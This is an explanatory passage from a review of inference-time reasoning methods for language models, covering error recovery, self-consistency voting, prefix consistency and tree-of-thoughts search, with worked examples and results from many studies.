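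The form of the answer and the kind of model can explain most of the remaining disagreement. In a four-step solution, the final answer first appears in the last line. A reasoning model writes a much longer chain, and often reaches an answer well before the end and uses the remaining text to check it. An error planted 90% of the way through such a chain may come after the correct result, so the model can return to that result. Jia and Mu's latest errors, planted at 75%, also left room for more steps. "Late" therefore means different things in these studies. The effect of an error seems to depend on whether it replaces the result that the answer will repeat, and on how much correct work the model can still use.

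### Newer models

Most of these experiments use open models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models in Aravindan and Kejriwal's comparison, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are about a year old. They recovered from nearly every planted error on problems that were easy for them. This is weak evidence of how current models handle problems near the limit of their ability, where Jia and Mu's work suggests more errors would spread.

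The more recent *SecondChance* (2026) tests how agents recover from errors at 129 checkpoints in their tasks. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a plan to follow. These figures understate its ability, since 15 of the errors cannot be fixed and another 57 have no known fix. The task is also harder than continuing a word problem, because an agent may have to undo a mistake's effects as well as correct it. In one environment, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors when it had a plan but never completed a recovery.

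## Voting over many chains

Self-consistency samples many chains of thought and returns their most common answer, without correcting any of the chains. In the apple problem, a chain containing the error 23 − 20 = 13 still ends at 19, and the method succeeds only if more chains end at 9 than at any other answer. It can therefore work without the model detecting any mistake, but it relies on the wrong chains reaching different answers.

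### The original results

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, compared a vote over 40 sampled chains with a single greedy chain. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM 540B, from 17.1% to 27.7% for LaMDA 137B, and from 4.1% to 7.3% for UL2 20B.

In one example from the self-consistency paper, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM's greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, leaving out the last 15 miles. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Checking the greedy chain's arithmetic would not have exposed the missing step, because the subtraction was correct, but the two chains that reach 25 can outvote it.

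Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains tend to agree on the answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect chains reach different answers. In one experiment, they replaced the numbers in their worked examples' reasoning with random ones. LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K with greedy decoding fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but a vote over 40 chains still reached 23.4%. That fits the hypothesis, though an average over a benchmark can't show whether incorrect chains disagree on any particular question.

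### When the right answer wins

Suppose that a model's chains on some question end in answer $a$ with probability $p(a)$. As the number of chains grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the most probable answer. The right answer $a^*$ therefore wins in the long run if

$$p(a^*)>p(a)\quad\text{for every wrong answer } a.$$

To win the vote, the correct answer has to be the most common one, but it doesn't need a majority. The table compares two questions on which a single chain is right 40% of the time. On the first, six wrong answers each come up 10% of the time. On the second, one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, and the remaining 10% is spread over answers that rarely repeat. The figures are approximate and assume ties are broken at random.

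| Chains | Vote is right, six wrong answers at 10% | Vote is right, one wrong answer at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 40 | 99% | 25% |
| 400 | Nearly 100% | 2% |

The speed depends on the margin $\gamma$ between the two most common answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with $m$ possible answers, a vote over $k$ chains returns the most common one with probability at least

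$$1-(m-1)\,e^{-k\gamma^2/2}.$$

For the first question ($m=7$, $\gamma=0.3$), this bound guarantees a 99% chance of success only with 143 or more chains, although about 40 are enough in practice. It still correctly implies that halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of chains needed. On the second question, the wrong answer leads by a margin of only 0.1, so adding chains slowly lowers the chance of success.

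In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) measured how often the right answer wins without a majority. They analysed 256 chains on each of 500 competition mathematics problems, all generated by Llama-3.2-1B, a small model whose single chains were right about 27% of the time. The right answer had a majority on 20% of the problems and was the most common answer on 45%. So more than half of the vote's successes came on problems where at least half of the chains were wrong, which is good evidence that wrong answers scatter. But at least one chain was right on 88% of the problems, so on nearly half of all the problems the model produced the right answer and the vote did not select it. The vote's accuracy had almost stopped rising by 64 chains.

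### What an additional vote is worth

Researchers often describe the limits of voting in terms of correlated errors. Score each of $N$ chains 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $s$ be the chance of a 1 and $\rho$ the correlation between any two scores. The average score then has variance

$$\frac{s(1-s)}{N}\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big],$$

because each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs adds a covariance of $\rho\,s(1-s)$ to the variance of the total. Independent chains would give $s(1-s)/N$, so the $N$ correlated chains carry as much information as

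$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight votes at $\rho=0.3$, which are worth about 2.6. However many chains the model adds, their worth never exceeds $1/\rho$, or about 3.3 in this case.

Chains on the same question don't influence each other, though the formula may suggest they do. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions with the same model and found a correlation of only about 0.0007 once the question was fixed. Across a whole benchmark the correlation was 0.4 to 0.6, because questions differ in difficulty. If one chain gets a question right, the question is probably easy, so another chain will probably get it right too. The effective number therefore describes how precisely a set of chains measures a model's accuracy on a benchmark, and it doesn't determine which answer wins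 the vote on a given question. Forty chains on one question are forty independent draws, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, that answer will still tend to win the vote.

### Hurting most questions while raising the average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted how often voting lowers accuracy on a question. The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and two small models without reasoning training. Bahuguna drew at least 64 chains per question and compared the expected accuracy of a single chain with that of a 64-chain vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions but raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions but raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3%.

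Ten invented questions show how both can be true:

| Questions | Share of chains with the right answer | Accuracy of one chain | Accuracy of a very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20%, behind a wrong answer | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 50%, ahead of every wrong answer | 50% | 100% |
| All 10 | | 32% | 40% |

Voting lowers accuracy on six questions and raises it on four, but the six lose only 20 percentage points each, while the four gain 50 each. In general, a correct answer that loses the vote must have less than half of the chains, so voting can't lower accuracy on a question by more than 50 points. With four options, a correct answer can win with little more than a quarter of the chains, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. Bahuguna's largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

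The count of harmed questions includes even those with a small loss, and Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell which questions voting helps and which it harms is still better off voting, by 2.7 points with Qwen and 4.0 with Llama. The harm would matter in practice if people could recognise in advance the questions on which the vote will fail.

Agreement among the chains was not a reliable sign that an answer was right. When at least three quarters of the chains agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Bahuguna also tried a rule that draws eight chains, accepts their answer if at least six agree, and otherwise takes the full vote. It used about two thirds of the chains and matched the full vote's accuracy to within 0.2 points. Bahuguna calls the failure of agreement unexplained, but this rule had little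 chance of being more accurate than the full vote, because when six of eight chains agree, the full vote will nearly always return the same answer. Stopping early therefore saves computation but does not avoid errors.

A benchmark mixes questions of both kinds, so its average accuracy can also change direction as votes are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs five cases in which a single vote is right 75% of the time. In some of them, accuracy falls and later recovers, or rises and then falls.

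With only a few votes, a wrong answer can also win by chance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared a greedy chain with a vote over five chains, using models of at most a billion parameters. Voting turned a right answer wrong on 3 to 10.5% of questions and a wrong answer right on 4 to 12.5%. Overall, it raised accuracy in seven of their eight settings and lowered it by 3 points in the other. In 80 to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes.

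### Why reasoning models repeat their mistakes

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but Althoubi found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) that their wrong answers match more often. Most comparisons between reasoning models and other models are hard to interpret because the models also differ in size and training data. Althoubi avoided this problem by running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with and without their thinking mode, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Each model answered every question eight times.

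A collision occurs when two independently sampled wrong answers to the same question are identical. If a question has $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ are the answer $a$, the collision rate is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

which is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match. For five wrong answers of which three are 40 and the other two are different numbers, it is $(3\times2)/(5\times4)=0.3$. The table gives the average collision rate, and also the share of questions on which fewer than half of the chains were right. Althoubi calls those questions the "danger zone" because the right answer can lose the vote there. All figures run from thinking off to thinking on.

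| Benchmark | Collisions, 8B | Collisions, 32B | Danger zone, 8B | Danger zone, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

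Collisions rose in all ten comparisons. This might be because the questions a model still gets wrong with thinking on are ones with a tempting wrong answer, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Collisions rose again in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions. Only three of the nine differences were clear on their own, so the evidence is mostly that all nine went the same way. Althoubi also reports that thinking reduced the number of distinct answers, for example from 522 to 339 for the 8B model on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer wrong answers to count.

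On MATH-500, voting removed about the same share of a single chain's errors with thinking on as with it off, even though the extra collisions with thinking on should make voting less useful. An eight-way vote raised Qwen3-8B from 84.4% to 89.4% with thinking off, removing 32% of the errors, but only from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on, removing 31%. For the 32B model, voting removed 30% of the errors with thinking off and 29% with it on.

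Thinking has two opposite effects on the vote. When most chains are wrong, the right answer can still win if the wrong answers scatter, but collisions make this less likely. Among danger-zone questions with at least one right chain, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for others, although that gap could be due to chance. But thinking also shrank the danger zone, on average from 36.9% of questions to 13.6%. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, thinking cut the errors of a single chain to a third and the danger zone by slightly more, so the vote could repair about the same share of errors. Its lower success on the remaining hard questions offset the small difference. This balance did not hold on the other four benchmarks combined, where voting removed 16% of the errors of the reasoning models and 9% of those of the models without reasoning.

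Voting can change little when a model is already highly accurate. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) asked models each question from the American law school admission test five times. On one official test, GPT-5 scored 97.4% with or without voting. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made no right answers wrong. When GPT-5 was wrong, it usually gave the same wrong option all five times. For a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, voting corrected 98 answers and made 58 right answers wrong. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also found that the gains from voting level off early in newer models and sometimes reverse at high sample counts.

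### Counting confident chains for more

Wang and colleagues tested in 2022 whether a vote improves when chains in which the model is more confident count for more. They weighted each chain by its probability, adjusted for length. This made little difference to PaLM 540B, which scored 74.1% on GSM8K with these weights and 74.4% with equal weights, because the model gave all its chains similar probabilities. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that weighting by probability often did worse than plain voting on newer Qwen3 models.

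Althoubi's much broader test covered seven ways of weighting the votes, based on signals such as token probabilities, the length of the chain and the number of hedging words, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat plain voting by more than chance would explain. Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, but they differed too rarely to affect accuracy much.

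Results from Bahuguna help explain why. On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence can be measured by how much more probable it makes its chosen letter than the next-best one. Even in chains whose answer differed from the most common one, Qwen2.5-7B typically favoured the chosen letter by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Across all questions, right chains were somewhat more likely than wrong ones to pass a fixed confidence threshold (82.0% against 76.2%), but there was no detectable difference between right and wrong chains on the same question. Confidence therefore helps separate easy questions from hard ones, but voting requires a choice between chains on the same question.

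What a signal indicates can also depend on whether the model's thinking mode is on. When Althoubi combined six signals to predict whether Qwen3-8B was right, a high answer probability counted towards the answer being correct with thinking off, but against it with thinking on. Weights tuned in one mode could therefore make predictions worse in the other.

### Giving the voters different prompts

If chains from one prompt tend to share a mistake, chains from different prompts might make different mistakes. Nitarach tested this in AIMO 3, a 2026 competition in which a program had to solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems in five hours on a single graphics processor. The main model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, made eight attempts per problem. The three alternative prompts were instructions to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, and to classify the problem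 and then apply a standard technique.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt for all eight | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five standard, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three standard, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All eight small cases | 37 |
| All eight backwards | 39 |
| All eight classify | 36 |

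The table shows that variety brought no large benefit, but it doesn't establish Nitarach's conclusion that more variety made the results worse. Each mixture has only one score, and the standard setup's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.7. Changing the model had a much larger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with eight attempts but solved only 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt had less time.

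The proposed explanation is that sampling at a high temperature had already made the errors independent. As evidence, Nitarach estimated the correlation between attempts on each problem and found it negative every time. But the formula used gives $-1/(N-1)$ for $N$ attempts, however many are right. With eight attempts the result is always −0.143, so these estimates provide no information about the model. Bay and Yearick's comparison of repeated sessions is better support for the same idea, although it comes from a much smaller model.

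If the chains on a question are already independent, a new prompt can help only by making the right answer more common relative to the wrong ones. The alternative prompts probably didn't do that, since each scored below the standard average when used alone. Wang and colleagues got a similar result in 2022 with LaMDA 137B on GSM8K. The model scored 19.2% with forty different orderings of the worked examples and 27.7% with forty samples from one prompt. However, they decoded greedily with each ordering, which probably made the chains less varied.

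### Weighing answers by whether they come back

Prefix consistency has been more successful. It weights an answer by whether the model reaches it again from most of the way through the same chain. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, describe the following procedure:

1. Sample a chain and record its answer.
2. Cut the chain after 75% of its tokens, let the model write a new ending, and record the second answer.
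3. If the two answers match, give that answer a weight of 1. If they differ, give each a smaller weight, which is 1/8 in the version that favours repeated answers most.
4. Repeat for all the chains, add up the weights and return the answer with the highest total.

Suppose five chains on Henry's bicycle trip answer 25, 25, 40, 40 and 40. A plain vote returns 40. The model then rewrites the chains' endings and gets 25, 25, 40, 25 and 30. If a chain repeats its answer, that answer scores 1. If the answer changes, the old and new answers each score ⅛. The answer 25 scores 2⅛ from two repeats and one change, while 40 scores 1¼ from one repeat and two changes, so 25 wins.

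The method depends on right answers recurring more often than wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues found this in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four benchmarks. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science problems, right answers recurred 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. The smallest gap was 45.0% against 37.5%, for a 9-billion-parameter model on the same problems. Iwase and colleagues don't establish the cause, but some wrong chains may go wrong only in the last quarter, after the cut, so a new ending can avoid the mistake.

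How much this helps is easiest to calculate when only two answers are possible. Let $\pi$ be the share of chains with the right answer, and let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. A chain whose two answers differ adds the same weight to both sides, so only repeated answers affect the outcome. In a large vote, the right answer wins if $\pi r_C>(1-\pi)r_W$, which is the same as

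$$\pi>\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}.$$

Plain voting would need $\pi>50\%$. That threshold drops to about 25% at 66.0% and 22.3%, but only to about 45% at 45.0% and 37.5%.

Across the 20 combinations, prefix consistency achieved 99% of the gain from plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, counting the tokens used for the new endings. The largest reduction was 21-fold, but this depends heavily on the 99% target. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, one of the two cases with the largest reduction, plain voting needed 107,000 tokens per problem to reach 90% of its gain and 2.5 million to reach 99%, a difference of only about 1.5 percentage points in accuracy. At the 90% target, the reduction was roughly twofold.

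Prefix consistency can also exceed the accuracy at which plain voting levels off. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-question competition, plain voting levelled off at 90.0% for GPT-OSS-120B and 57.6% for Ministral3-14B, while prefix consistency reached 93.0% and 61.6%, a gain of about one question for each model. For Nemotron3-30B, whose single chains were already right 90.2% of the time on the same competition, prefix consistency needed more tokens than plain voting.

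### When the right answer is outvoted or missing

Reading the chains can sometimes recover a right answer that few of them reached. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) merge the steps that several chains share, find where the chains diverge, and have a model judge which branch has the better reasoning. They also train the judge not to favour a branch just because more chains took it. With models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat majority voting by about 3 points on average. On GSM8K questions where the majority was wrong but at least one chain was right, the method found the right answer 65% of the time.

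A method that only chooses among existing answers can't help when no chain has the right one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often this happens with three reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. A vote over 16 chains was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 chains had the right answer in only 43% of cases.

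They then drew eight more responses per question and replaced the vote when enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning from the same model almost never changed the result. When the vote was wrong, the new chains usually failed to agree on an answer. Asking the model to write programs and running them did better. When at least six of the eight results had to match, this corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answer wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from running the code or from setting up the problem differently.

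Adding responses from a more accurate model also corrected more answers than it made wrong. But voting over both models' chains never clearly beat voting over the more accurate model's chains alone, even when that model had only eight chains and the combined vote added sixteen from the weaker model to those same eight.

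## Searching a tree of partial solutions

Self-consistency votes on finished chains, so it can't stop a bad step from spoiling a chain. Tree of thoughts is designed to discard the bad step before later steps build on it. This works only if the proposer generates a better step and the evaluator rates it above the bad one while the solution is still unfinished.

### Four design choices and two algorithms

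Yao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers, using each exactly once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. The other tasks were 5×5 crosswords and short passages whose four paragraphs had to end in four given sentences. Each task needed its own version of the four design choices:

| | Game of 24 | Crosswords | Passages |
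|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | One equation, with the numbers left over | One word | A plan for the whole passage |
| Proposer | One prompt that asks for a list of next equations | Five requests with confidence levels, merged into a ranking | Five independent samples |
| Evaluator | "Sure", "maybe" or "impossible", asked three times | Whether each remaining clue can still be filled | Five votes for the best plan |
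| Search order | Level by level, keeping five states | Down one branch, for up to 100 steps | Level by level, keeping one state |

The Game of 24 evaluator looks a few steps ahead. It should approve 5, 5 and 14, because they add up to 24, and reject 1, 2 and 3, because they are too small to reach it.

The level-by-level search is called breadth-first. It takes a problem $x$, a number of candidates $k$, a number of steps $T$ and a width $b$:

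1. Start with one state, the problem itself: $S_0=\{x\}$.
2. At step $t$, extend every state kept so far with each of its proposed thoughts: $S'_t=\{[s,z] : s\in S_{t-1},\ z\in G(p_\theta,s,k)\}$.
3. Score all the new states: $V_t=V(p_\theta,S'_t)$.
4. Keep the $b$ states with the highest scores as $S_t$ and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $t=T$, then write the answer from the best state in $S_T$.

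The candidates at each level all extend states kept from the level before, so this version does not backtrack to states discarded in step 4.

The depth-first version does. It is a procedure that calls itself, starting from a state $s$ at step $t$ with a score threshold $v_{th}$:

1. If $t>T$, write an answer from $s$ and record it.
2. Otherwise, propose $k$ next thoughts and sort them, most promising first.
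3. Score the state $s'$ that the first thought leads to. If $V(s')>v_{th}$, run the whole procedure on $s'$ at step $t+1$.
4. If the score is too low, prune $s'$, which means skipping it and everything that could follow from it.
5. Go on to the next thought. When none are left, return to the parent state and try its next thought.

Step 5 lets the search undo a choice that looked good but didn't lead to a solution. It does not recover states rejected in step 4, because the search returns only to states that the evaluator accepted.

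### The Game of 24 on 4, 9, 10 and 13

Suppose a model begins its chain of thought by adding the first two numbers, 4 + 9 = 13. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. The addition is correct, and every later calculation may be too, but the chain will fail unless the model starts again.

There are 30 possible first steps, ignoring negative differences, because each of the six pairs of numbers has a sum, a product, a difference and two quotients. Only four of the 30 can lead to 24: 13 − 9, 10 − 4, 13 − 10 and 9 + 10.

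A breadth-first search of width five can keep both 4 + 9 = 13 and 13 − 9 = 4 as first steps. The first leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. The second leaves 4, 4 and 10, from which the only useful next step is 10 − 4 = 6. That leaves 4 and 6, and the third step is 4 × 6 = 24. The model then combines the three equations into (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. The search can succeed even if the evaluator mistakenly rates 10, 13 and 13 as "maybe", because that state takes up only one of the five places. Rejecting 4, 4 and 10 would be much worse, because the search would fail if none of the five openings it kept could lead to 24.

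### The 2023 results and what they cost

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 puzzles that people find relatively hard:

| Procedure | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree search, width 1 | 45% |
| Tree search, width 5 | 74% |

About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first step. Voting helped little, partly because a puzzle can have several correct expressions, which split the vote.

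"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 chains solved it. On most tasks, choosing that chain would require knowing the answer, but here a short program can do it. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) checks expressions this way with SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The 49% is therefore achievable in practice. If each chain had a 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 independent chains would solve 98% of the puzzles, far more than 49%. So GPT-4's chains must have had almost no chance on many of the puzzles, and the search solved some of those.

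The best of 100 chains is also the fairer comparison because the search generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, against 6,700 for 100 chains and about 67 for one. The search still cost more, at $0.74 against $0.47, because each call also has to read a prompt. Yao and colleagues list 1,400 prompt tokens for the search, but $0.74 implies about 14,000 at the prices of the time. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites a nearly fourfold gain in efficiency over parallel sampling on the Game of 24, which it calls a toy problem.

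*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared tree search with self-consistency at equal budgets on the same puzzles. With GPT-4, self-consistency stopped improving early and tree search did much better. With the weaker GPT-3.5, tree search did considerably worse than self-consistency, even with an improved evaluation prompt. Yao and colleagues had reported that GPT-3.5 solved 19% of the puzzles with tree search and 3% with a single chain, but tree search used far more computation in that comparison.

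The gain was smaller on passages. GPT-4 rated their coherence at 7.56 out of 10 with tree-of-thoughts and 6.93 with chain-of-thought. Having the model revise a directly written passage up to five times did about as well, at 7.67.

The crosswords show what pruning and backtracking contribute. There were only 20 puzzles, so each is worth 5 percentage points in the last column.

| Version | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
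|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Full tree search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| Full search, with the best state chosen by comparison with the solution | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

Removing backtracking hurt results most, but that version also had only 20 steps instead of 100 and could overwrite earlier words, so the lack of backtracking may not explain the whole drop. Pruning helped on average but also discarded correct work, because GPT-4 sometimes judged a correctly filled grid impossible when it didn't recognise a rare word. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, three of which the normal search could not solve within 100 steps. It submitted only one of the four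 solutions, because the rule for choosing a final state picked the wrong state for the others.

### When the evaluator drops the right path

Suppose only one path leads to a solution, and the evaluator wrongly drops it with probability $w$ at each level. The path survives $T$ levels with probability $(1-w)^T$. At $w=10\%$, it survives three levels 73% of the time but ten levels only 35% of the time. This is the same formula as for compounding errors in a single chain, with the evaluator's error rate in place of the writer's.

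A second viable path helps a great deal if the evaluator's mistakes are independent. With two viable paths at every level, the evaluator discards both only 1% of the time at each level, so the probability that at least one survives ten levels is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. If the two paths look wrong for the same reason, that probability falls back towards 35%.

More candidates can also crowd out the right one. If one viable state competes for five places and each of 40 wrong states has an independent 5% chance of outscoring it, about two will do so on average, and the viable state will keep its place 95% of the time. With 200 wrong states, about ten will outscore it on average, and it will keep its place only about 3% of the time. In practice, a larger sample usually contains more viable states too, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

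Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found this kind of crowding out in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They used two models with 7 billion parameters and trained separate evaluators, some to estimate the chance that a partial solution would end correctly and others to judge each step. At every level, the search kept $b$ partial solutions and sampled eight continuations of each. They compared the search's $b$ finished solutions with $b$ independent chains, and counted a problem as solved if any solution in the set was correct.

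With $b=1$, search was clearly better, in some settings by more than 20 percentage points. But on the competition problems in MATH, independent sampling overtook search guided by the first kind of evaluator at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search generated roughly eight times as much text, so the comparison favoured it. For DeepSeekMath 7B, search trailed by 3.1 points on the easiest MATH problems and by 23.9 on the hardest, where its ability to discard bad steps should have been most useful.

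To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89% of failed searches, the model had produced valid partial solutions at some level and the evaluator had dropped all of them. The test is lenient, since a completion can be right by luck or after repairing an error. The model also had 64 candidates per level, so it seldom failed to produce a valid one. Even so, selection was clearly the main problem. Choosing which partial solutions to keep at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, made the search keep a valid path more often, by 1.6 to 11.8 points depending on the problems and the amount of randomness. They measured this gain at individual levels, so it doesn't show how many more problems the whole search would solve.

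### A better proposer or a better evaluator

Other experiments suggest that the proposer matters more. Three groups swapped stronger and weaker models between the two roles in the Game of 24. The first two used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The third, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), used Llama 3 models with 70 and 8 billion parameters in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*.

| Proposer | Evaluator | Yao and colleagues | Wang, Jain and colleagues | Chen, Wang and colleagues |
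|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Stronger | 74% | 76% | 33.8% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 64% | 72% | 33.4% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 31% | 38% | 1.9% |
| Weaker | Weaker | 19% | – | 1.3% |

Weakening the proposer did far more harm in every case. The large Llama model was better at finding steps that could still lead to 24. Both Llama models had trouble with the opening, where fewer than a quarter of their proposals were viable. The smaller one also struggled to combine three correct equations into one expression and often copied an example from the prompt instead.

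Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger evaluator brings only marginal gains. That holds between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but with a 2-billion-parameter evaluator, the large proposer solved only 10.8% of the puzzles, about the same as the 10.4% it solved with a plain chain of thought. In a separate experiment, they replaced the evaluator with a simulated one whose accuracy they could set, and success rose with accuracy for every proposer. So the evaluator's accuracy matters, but above a certain size, a larger model was not much more accurate at this task.

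A weaker evaluator can therefore save a lot of money for a small loss of accuracy. In experiments by Wang, Jain and colleagues, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator cut the cost of 100 puzzles from $159.87 to $33.53 and lowered accuracy by four percentage points. Dropping states at random reduced accuracy steeply, and asking the evaluator once instead of three times also reduced it significantly.

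Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, propose that researchers report such costs in a common form,

$$C_{\text{total}}\approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}}+2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}}+C_{\text{verify}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens for the proposer ("policy") and the evaluator, and $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the cost of any outside check. If both process the same number of tokens, replacing a 70-billion-parameter evaluator with an 8-billion one saves 44% of the cost of running the models.

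### How accurate is accurate enough

The best-known threshold comes from *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024), in which CodeLlama-13B wrote programs to answer database questions and GSM8K problems. Re-ranking, the simplest way to use an evaluator, scored five complete programs and returned the one with the highest score. The tree search built programs piece by piece, completing each partial program so that the evaluator could score a finished one.

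They first simulated evaluators that gave the correct score with a chosen probability and the opposite score otherwise. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At 90%, it improved sharply and outperformed re-ranking. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking.

Real evaluators fell short of this threshold. The next table shows results on Spider, a set of database questions. Accuracy is how often the evaluator scored a correct program above a wrong one.

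| Evaluator | Accuracy | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading the program | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5, also seeing the program's output | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained for the task, also seeing the output | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Simulated, always correct | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

Tree search still had no advantage when the evaluator's measured accuracy was 90%. One likely reason is that the simulated mistakes were random, so a good program that got a bad score in one place could get a good score in another. A real evaluator that misjudges a program will probably misjudge similar ones as well. Search also looks for high scores, so it tends to find the wrong programs that the evaluator overrates. With the trained evaluator, re-ranking got 28 Spider questions right that tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the evaluator had scored a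 wrong program higher than a correct one. In the other 11, the search ended before it found a correct program.

An evaluator with high overall accuracy can also miss most wrong answers. Wang, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge its own GSM8K answers, and 93.7% of its verdicts were right. It approved 99.2% of the correct answers but caught only 15.6% of the wrong ones. Such an evaluator would rarely drop a good path, but it would do little to separate good paths from bad ones, which is the reason the search uses an evaluator.

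### Later tests

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists the 90% figure as a requirement for tree search. Newer experiments test it only indirectly, because they use real evaluators instead of setting the evaluator's accuracy.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, paired a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with an evaluator trained to score reasoning steps. Across 23 sets of problems, picking the best-scored of eight complete chains gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. The most accurate tree search reached 71.9%, which was not significantly different, and generated considerably more tokens. At least one of the eight chains was right 79.8% of the time, so the evaluator failed to pick an available correct solution about 7% of the time.

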